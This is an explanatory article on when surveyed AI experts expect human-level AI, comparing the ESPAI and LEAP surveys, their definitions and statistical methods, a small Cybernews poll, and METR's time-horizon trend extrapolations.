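# Human-level artificial intelligence: when experts expect it, and how they weigh its benefits and dangers

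## What human-level AI means and who counts as an expert on it

Human-level artificial intelligence means machines that can do people's intellectual work or, on stricter definitions, all of their work. There is no agreed test for whether it has arrived. Researchers have asked one another since the 1970s when they expect it and whether they fear it, and governments and investors are now interested in the answers. Those answers depend heavily on who the respondents were and what they understood the term to mean.

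Two survey projects supply much of the evidence. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) polls people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page for the survey's latest round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the US public.

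### From the Dartmouth proposal to the first polls

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a research workshop at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that promises of general human-level AI within a few decades soon followed.

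The earliest poll found dates from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach "intelligence at adult human level". Ten years was the choice of 1%, while 17% chose twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. Michie also asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, and most of the others substantial. In 2006 the organisers of an anniversary conference at Dartmouth asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never".

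Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take part in a poll in 2012 and 2013, and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI (as defined below) by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. One group strongly influenced the overall 50% date: people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and were committed to building it. They supplied 72 of the replies, and their median was also 2040. The other three groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of them critical of large claims; members of the Greek AI association; and the hundred most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 answered. Their medians were between 2048 and 2050, which is why the result is usually summarized as "around 2040 to 2050".

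### The definitions

Müller and Bostrom thought the phrase "human-level" would put some respondents off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was, and needed persuading to answer.

The ESPAI team kept the name HLMI but made its definition stricter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition changes "most" to "every" and "at least as well" to "better", and adds a condition on cost. Respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judge feasibility regardless of whether anyone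 would adopt the machines. HLMI without a qualifier means this stricter version.

The shared name causes mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, quotes Müller and Bostrom's wording as if it were the question ESPAI respondents had answered, which turns a forecast about every task into one about most professions. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers then checked it.

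ESPAI also asks about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, the question concerns feasibility, not adoption. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents placed a 50% chance of FAOL more than sixty years later than a 50% chance of HLMI, even though the two thresholds are nearly the same by definition, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, just before they answered the FAOL question, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or forecast adoption instead of feasibility. If any of these explanations is right, the answers depend on more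 than the definition.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a looser term, and its meaning varies with the speaker. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while other researchers score machines against human psychological tests. LEAP's definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is more exact. It requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

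Superintelligence is a higher threshold, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that does every job slightly better and slightly more cheaply than people would count as HLMI without being superintelligent. How quickly superintelligence would follow HLMI is a separate forecast.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences. The usual standard is a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which some forecasters translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long, as with factories that gained from electrification two to four decades after first adopting it.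 They can also be short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

### Testing the definitions on one system

The 2023 ESPAI respondents would have found it odd for a system to prove new theorems and write software better than leading specialists, yet be unable to fit a pipe and fail at some office work. They expected it to take 17 years before machines could wire a new house and 22 before they could prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026.

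| Definition | Does the system meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | No | One task out of reach is enough, and fitting a pipe is a task |
| FAOL | No | Plumbers still have work that the system cannot do |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Unclear | Whether the jobs it can do amount to "most" professions |
| AGI (LEAP) | Depends on the office work | Whether it misses more than a tenth of the desk tasks in any one occupation |
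| Superintelligence | No | It is far ahead in two domains and behind people in others |
| Transformative AI | Possibly | Only the size of its effect on the economy or society |

Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified what they meant by "most" professions. Counting job titles gives a rare profession the same weight as a common one, while counting workers gives more weight to common professions, so an AI system might qualify under one count but not the other.

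LEAP's definition ignores the pipe, because plumbing is mainly physical work, but the office failures can disqualify the system. Suppose bookkeeping consists of 40 useful desk tasks. The system must beat a bookkeeper in the top 10% on at least 36 of them. If it does so on only 35, it is not AGI, however well it does in other occupations. It also would not qualify if its developer kept it for internal use, because the definition covers only commercial systems.

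HLMI and FAOL, by contrast, can be met by several machines together. A plumbing robot from another company could fill the gap, so the verdict "no" applies to this system alone and not necessarily to the state of technology. Some researchers object that abilities this uneven make any single threshold meaningless. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering all tasks stays coherent however uneven the abilities are. That seems right, but it means that a forecast of HLMI is a forecast of when machines will master the last and hardest task.

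### What the percentages mean

The probabilities in these surveys are subjective, meaning that each measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. Human-level AI will arrive once or not at all, so there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. Subjective probabilities can still be better or worse. If a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur.

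ESPAI pays people for taking part. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy, which Murphy and colleagues base on "proper" scoring rules, under which an honest answer is the best strategy. The best-known example is the Brier score. A forecaster who states a probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. If the forecaster actually believes the probability is *p*, the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when the forecaster answers honestly and *q* equals *p*.

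A timeline should give a probability for each date. Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points on it. Some name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and others give the probability that it will arrive by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average crosses 50%.

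A forecaster who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 thinks it is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or not at all. The forecaster might give 2042 itself a probability of only two or three per cent, and arrival in 2033 or 2060 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

LEAP's spring 2026 round shows how wide such a forecast can be. Experts estimated when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. Their median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The assumption matters as well, because the median expert gave it only an 80% chance of being true. Multiplying the two figures leaves a 40% chance by 2050, and pushes the date of even odds to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough arithmetic, since it combines the medians of two questions.)

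The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Müller and Bostrom report a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of existing. Respondents could not choose a year before 2012 but could go as late as 5000, so a few very distant answers raised the mean and hardly changed the median. For the 90% level, 16.5% of respondents answered "never", and the median and mean both exclude these answers. The median could have included them by ranking "never" after every year, but a mean can only be calculated from numbers.

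Some percentages in these surveys are predictions of how a panel will vote, not probabilities of an event. In LEAP's first round, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that someone can be almost certain a candidate will get 23% of the vote without giving that candidate a 23% chance of winning. The objection and the institute's correction are in the comments on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

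### Who the experts are

Published researchers know what current methods can do and have seen earlier obstacles overcome, but they have no special training in forecasting or in the economics and politics that also affect the pace of progress. The 2023 ESPAI survey went to about 20,000 of them, everyone who could be reached who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, and 15% took part. People alarmed about AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace, in *FAQ*, a note on the survey's methods, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that just 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expect HLMI sooner than the rest, so their underrepresentation makes the published dates slightly too late.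 Another bias may make the dates too early, because people who doubt that AI has much of a future are less likely to make a career of it.

Laboratory staff can see unreleased models and internal records of how much research AI already does, which outsiders mostly cannot. They also have money and reputations at stake, and their leaders' forecasts are partly meant to persuade investors and recruits. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, he was describing his own company's product. Such forecasts may still be right, and the funding they attract may even help make them come true. But survey organizers get fewer responses from laboratory staff than they would like. Employees of the top laboratories made up 18% of the people LEAP invited and 8% of those who responded.

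Economists know how slowly firms have reorganised around earlier technologies. That is the right expertise for questions about growth and jobs, but it helps less in judging whether the next model will work. Policy analysts know about regulation, institutions and security. They are the largest group in LEAP, making up 119 of the 339 experts. Some work for organisations that campaign on the dangers of AI, such as the Future of Life Institute.

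Murphy and colleagues checked for one such slant. They found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has taken a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. (They defined ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.) Giving those respondents less weight, so that the sample matched the invitation list, hardly changed the results. But this kind of weighting corrects only for measured traits. If economists already fascinated by AI were more likely to reply than others of the same age and background, weighting by age and background would not correct for it.

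Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency; the others did unusually well on a public forecasting site. They are practised at thinking in probabilities and revising them, and they spend a median of 90 minutes on each LEAP survey, compared with 44 for the experts. But most lack technical knowledge of AI, and their skill at questions that resolve within a year or so may not carry over to a question that could take decades to resolve.

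LEAP's early rounds showed little sign that experts split into camps by background, such as bullish engineers and sceptical economists. *Introducing LEAP* reports 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, or 7.8%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, at between 68 and 119 people each, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, most of the disagreement among LEAP's experts is between people in the same line of work.

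## When surveyed experts expect human-level AI

Researchers in ESPAI's latest round gave HLMI, on average, a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. LEAP's experts expected AGI in about 2050 if it comes this century, and somewhat later without that condition. Both dates depend on how the organisers worded the questions and combined the answers, and some of those choices move the result by decades.

### Four rounds of ESPAI

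In 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When Grace (2022) announced the 2022 results, the expected wait had shortened by eight years, but six years had passed since the 2016 survey, so the date had moved only two years earlier. It then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six venues in 2023, up from two conferences in 2022, so the two rounds did not poll quite the same population. The 2024 round kept the six venues, and the date still moved five years earlier.

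AI Impacts' page for that round's report gives no date, and in October 2025 AI Impacts was still saying the results would come soon. Two articles, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio and *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, date the answers to December 2024 and their publication to September 2026. The answers were therefore 21 months old when they were published, and respondents had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026 when they gave them.

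For this round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies, as Portfolio reports.

### From three answers to one date

Respondents are randomly assigned to give either years for three fixed probabilities or probabilities for three fixed dates. For HLMI, those dates are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

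AI Impacts fits a two-parameter gamma curve to each person's answers by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities. Such a curve can match any two of the points exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that some curves missed a point badly. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. These bad misses were always at the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point, and curves that pass through all three points gave nearly the same overall result.

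The next step is to average the curves. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI exists by year *t*, the group's curve is

*F*(*t*) = [*F₁*(*t*) + *F₂*(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)] / *n*,

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5. Nobody in the group need have named that year. If one researcher gives 2042 a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%.

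Averaging the years instead would not work. In 2023, the mean answer for when HLMI reaches a 50% chance was 1,310 years away, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Taking the median probability for each year is a more plausible alternative. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 5%, a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 20%, a 95% and a 99% chance by 2100. The mean is 35% for 2040 and 71% for 2100, while the median is 10% and 95%. One optimist raises the mean above the median for 2040, and one sceptic lowers it below the median for 2100. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he compared. It stretches the published HLMI curve for 2023, which gives a 20% chance by 2031 and 80% only by 2110. He prefers the median, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

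### Framing effects and the 56-year gap

The raw answers show how much depends on the question. These are the medians from the 2023 round, before any curve fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
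| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for years typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. Those asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance by then, and a 50% chance only within 40 years, by 2063. Both groups came from the same population and were asked about the same machines. AI Impacts has found for many milestones that asking for probabilities by fixed dates produces later forecasts, so it uses both formats and pools the answers. That is sensible, but it makes the headline date a compromise between two formats whose results differ by about twenty years.

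The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger. In the 2024 round, the 50% date for FAOL was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI, although the two thresholds have nearly the same definition.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This is a mistake, because the question asks only about feasibility, but some respondents may have misread it the same way.

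The raw answers help a little in choosing between explanations. Curve fitting cannot explain the gap, because the raw medians in the table are already 50 years apart. Adamczewski also found that one large group of respondents gives a probability near zero for FAOL by 2080 and 2100, while another gives a probability near 100%. Answers about HLMI show no such split. If everyone had understood FAOL in the same way and disagreed only about technology, the HLMI answers should have split similarly. The split would make sense if some people were forecasting what machines will be able to do and others were forecasting a world without human surgeons and truck drivers. This evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody asked the respondents which they had in mind.

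Adamczewski proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, which, with the median in place of the mean, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled 50% date is 26 years later than the published HLMI date for the same round, a bigger difference than the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2024. If the FAOL answers rest on a misreading, pooling carries the misreading into the result. But reporting HLMI alone is also a choice, and it gives readers only the earlier of two dates that ought to agree. Adamczewski found that accounts of the survey mention the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL one.

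In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi argues that the 2023 responses contain further contradictions. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. Zvi thinks this makes no sense, because a machine that works differently from people and beats them at everything would be unlikely to beat them only narrowly. This is a less serious problem than the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because HLMI requires machines to be better by any margin, and respondents can consistently doubt that the margin will be large.

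These problems are reasons not to trust the dates to within a decade or two, but they cast much less doubt on the trend. AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions each time, so a misreading that makes the predicted dates later in one round should do the same in the next. The dates have moved earlier on both questions, even though researchers still answer the two inconsistently. The FAOL date moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

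### Who did not answer, and what respondents had to assume

Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. Grace, who leads the survey, points out that low response rates are normal for a mailing of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that ESPAI's response rate is no worse than that of similar surveys, but not that the people who did not reply would have given similar answers.

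Grace has better evidence about people who started the survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the question people skipped most, about when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90%. Any serious bias must therefore come from people who never began. In 2024 Grace added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them wrote that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

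Grace's strongest check for response bias leaves out everyone who has thought much about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It concerns the survey's questions about extinction, and she reports no similar check for the dates. Suppose that researchers who expect HLMI within twenty years were twice as likely to reply as the others. An even split among respondents would then mean that only a third of the people invited expected HLMI that soon. There is no evidence of a bias that strong, but the response rate alone cannot rule it out.

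A known gap in the sample probably biases the results in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the leading AI companies are under-represented because their staff publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If those staff agree with their employers' public forecasts more than academics do, the published dates are later than a representative sample would give.

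Respondents also had to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so the forecasts leave out the chance of a large war or a much worse pandemic. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on that assumption, but sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule it out, should put the overall chance at 45%. It is unclear whether an international agreement to slow AI down would count as a disruption, and respondents could easily have interpreted this differently.

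### LEAP and its progress scenarios

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, whereas LEAP surveys a standing panel, which makes it easier to tell whether respondents have changed their minds or the group itself has changed. In LEAP's first round, in the summer of 2025, and again in its eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Although AI improved a great deal in the nine months between rounds, the experts' mean rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the superforecasters', from 7.50 to 7.89.

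Panelists in the first round also considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between the two. The average expert expected that in 2030, 23% of the panel would vote for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one.

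The institute first announced this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It reworded its report after a forum writer known as titotal and others criticized it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected version in a December summary of the results.

The mistake was more than a matter of phrasing. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" has the same expected vote share as one who thinks the panel will be unanimous, with a 23% chance of unanimity for "rapid". Only the second expert gives a majority for rapid progress any chance. There is an upper limit to that chance, which follows from a standard result called Markov's inequality. If *S* is the share voting for rapid progress and *E*[*S*] is its expected value, then

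*P*(*S* ≥ 0.5) ≤ *E*[*S*] / 0.5 = 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46.

An expert whose expected share is 23% could therefore put the probability that at least half the panel will see rapid progress anywhere from zero to 46%. The original announcement gave one value from that range.

### LEAP's AGI forecast

The spring 2026 question avoids this problem because panelists estimated the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters both put it at 80%. If it happens, the median year is 2050 according to the experts and 2047 according to the superforecasters.

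For the experts, the multiplication that gave a 40% chance by 2050 also gives 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). If the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 50% may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. If the experts most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, their individual products are 86%, 40% and 6%, and the median is also 40%. But if the second expert's conditional answer is 20% and the third's is 50%, the products are 86%, 16% and 15%, and the median is 16%. Confidence and early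 dates probably do go together in the real panel, so the rough figures are unlikely to be that far off, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates how much the experts differ, because it describes only a typical expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that, across LEAP's early questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

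A vote by the panel is a practical way to settle a question that has no accepted test, but it means forecasters have to predict how the panel will vote as well as what AI will be able to do. AGI could exist for a year or two before half the panel is persuaded, particularly because LEAP's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation and few panelists will know how well a system performs in all of them. Panelists might also vote yes early, on a general impression without checking the criteria.

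There is also some doubt about the criteria, because the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI in two ways. The main text gives LEAP's definition, but according to a footnote, AGI arrives when a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote sets a higher standard of skill than the main text's 90th percentile, but omits the limit of five times the cost of human labour and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. A system that outperformed 95% of lawyers but not the best one could meet the main text's definition and fail the footnote's, while one that outperformed everybody at ten times the cost of human labour would meet only the footnote's. The panelists probably saw the main text's version, since it is worded as a survey question, and the footnote is probably a loose paraphrase. The institute does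 not explain the difference in the post.

LEAP's experts gave later dates than ESPAI's respondents, even though they answered sixteen months later and had seen more progress. Whichever wording they saw, they were also forecasting something easier than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. That should have made their dates earlier, so the definitions cannot explain why they are later. The difference may partly reflect the many economists and policy analysts on LEAP's panel, the institute's use of medians where AI Impacts averages curves, and the wait for a majority vote. ESPAI's respondents were also told to ignore disruptions, an assumption the institute does not mention in its account of its own question.

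### A poll in which AGI already exists

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of the respondents, 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, 19.4% expect it in three to five years, and 3.9% think it is impossible. The median respondent therefore expects AGI between 2029 and 2031, at least a decade before the HLMI date from ESPAI.

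Much of that difference comes from the definition. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Because "a wide range" doesn't mean every task, a system that proves theorems but fails at some office work could qualify, while LEAP's definition might exclude it and ESPAI's certainly would. A researcher could therefore tell Cybernews that AGI has arrived and tell AI Impacts that HLMI is twenty years away without contradiction.

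The sample is also small. The 22.3% represents 23 of 103 respondents. If the 103 were a random sample of all AI researchers, the usual margin of error would be eight points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that people who answer an online poll about AGI think differently from people who ignore it.

Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% say it already exists or will within five years. At least 19 of the 103 respondents hold both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. Six people also said that superintelligence already exists, although Cybernews defined it as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields.

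## Forecasts built on trends, and why informed people still disagree

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do today, fit a line to the results and extend it, instead of asking researchers for a date. The most cited trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Extended naively, it implies that AI systems will be able to complete year-long software projects in 2028, long before the survey medians of 2042 and 2050. Forecasting human-level AI from that trend requires several further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

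### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that ranged from a few seconds to a working day. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the fitted chance of success is

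*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ],

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50% whatever *k* is. The horizon describes how long the task takes a person. The model may finish it much faster.

The measurement is least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human timings for only five of them and estimated the other times. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By April, the interval for one model was 5 to 66 hours, Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

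The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested source of bias is that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. Their fast times would then make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

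*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, published on 20 November and based on new, harder tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons double about every 3.6 months.

### Extending the line

If horizons double every *D* months, the wait for a horizon of *H* hours is

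wait = *D* × log₂(*H* / 27).

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9.5 months at the latest pace. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. METR's January revision gives slower and faster rates for different periods, and the dates move accordingly:

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (89 days) | Models since 2024 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
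| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | Models since 2023 | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 6.4 months (196 days) | Models since 2019 | April 2028 | March 2030 |

The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, and the two reports were 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check because the task suites differ, but it suggests that the latest rate is plausible.

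An error in today's horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. If the 27-hour estimate is 2.3 times too high, every date in the 3.6-month row moves later by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months.

It is much less clear which horizon the forecasts should use as their target. In May 2025 Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, objected to readers who took the first version of the trend as a forecast of AGI within five years. Forecasters who rely on the trend share the doubt. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, asked when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and concluded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to that point. Earlier in the year Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought it required, at 80% success, from three years to one because a new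 model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At the latest pace, that cut brings the forecast forward by less than six months, but if no finite horizon is enough, the trend never reaches that point.

### Four premises between the trend and human-level AI

Anyone who uses the trend to forecast human-level AI assumes that it will continue, that METR's tasks represent real work, that AI systems that succeed half of the time will become reliable, and that AI will also become able to do physical work.

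Sceptics of the first premise point out that recent gains came with huge amounts of money and computing power, which may not continue, as Mother Jones notes in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Spending cannot multiply every year for long. But on the current trend the working month is less than a year away, and the companies have already committed much of the money for that period. The objection is stronger against forecasts that need the pace to hold into the 2030s.

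Data from inside the companies challenge the second premise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the benchmark misleads people about both the level and the speed of progress. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success, which is 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates derived from METR's scale.

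Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but the horizon doubles about every five months, which is not much slower than on the benchmark. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and the 80% figures extend it well below the shortest tasks used to fit it. On this reading, Naam is right that dependable work is improving slowly, but agents are still getting better quickly at long tasks that they sometimes fail.

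Much of the twelvefold gap may come from the choice of which programmer to time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam accepts that a specialist who already knows the code could be up to ten times as fast. If the gap stays constant, closing it takes 3.6 more doublings, which pushes the dates back by 13 months. If it keeps growing, as Naam expects, the trend is of little use for predicting when machines will do the job.

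A separate problem is that some work is hard to check. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find models improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the remaining question is how far progress on these tasks lags.

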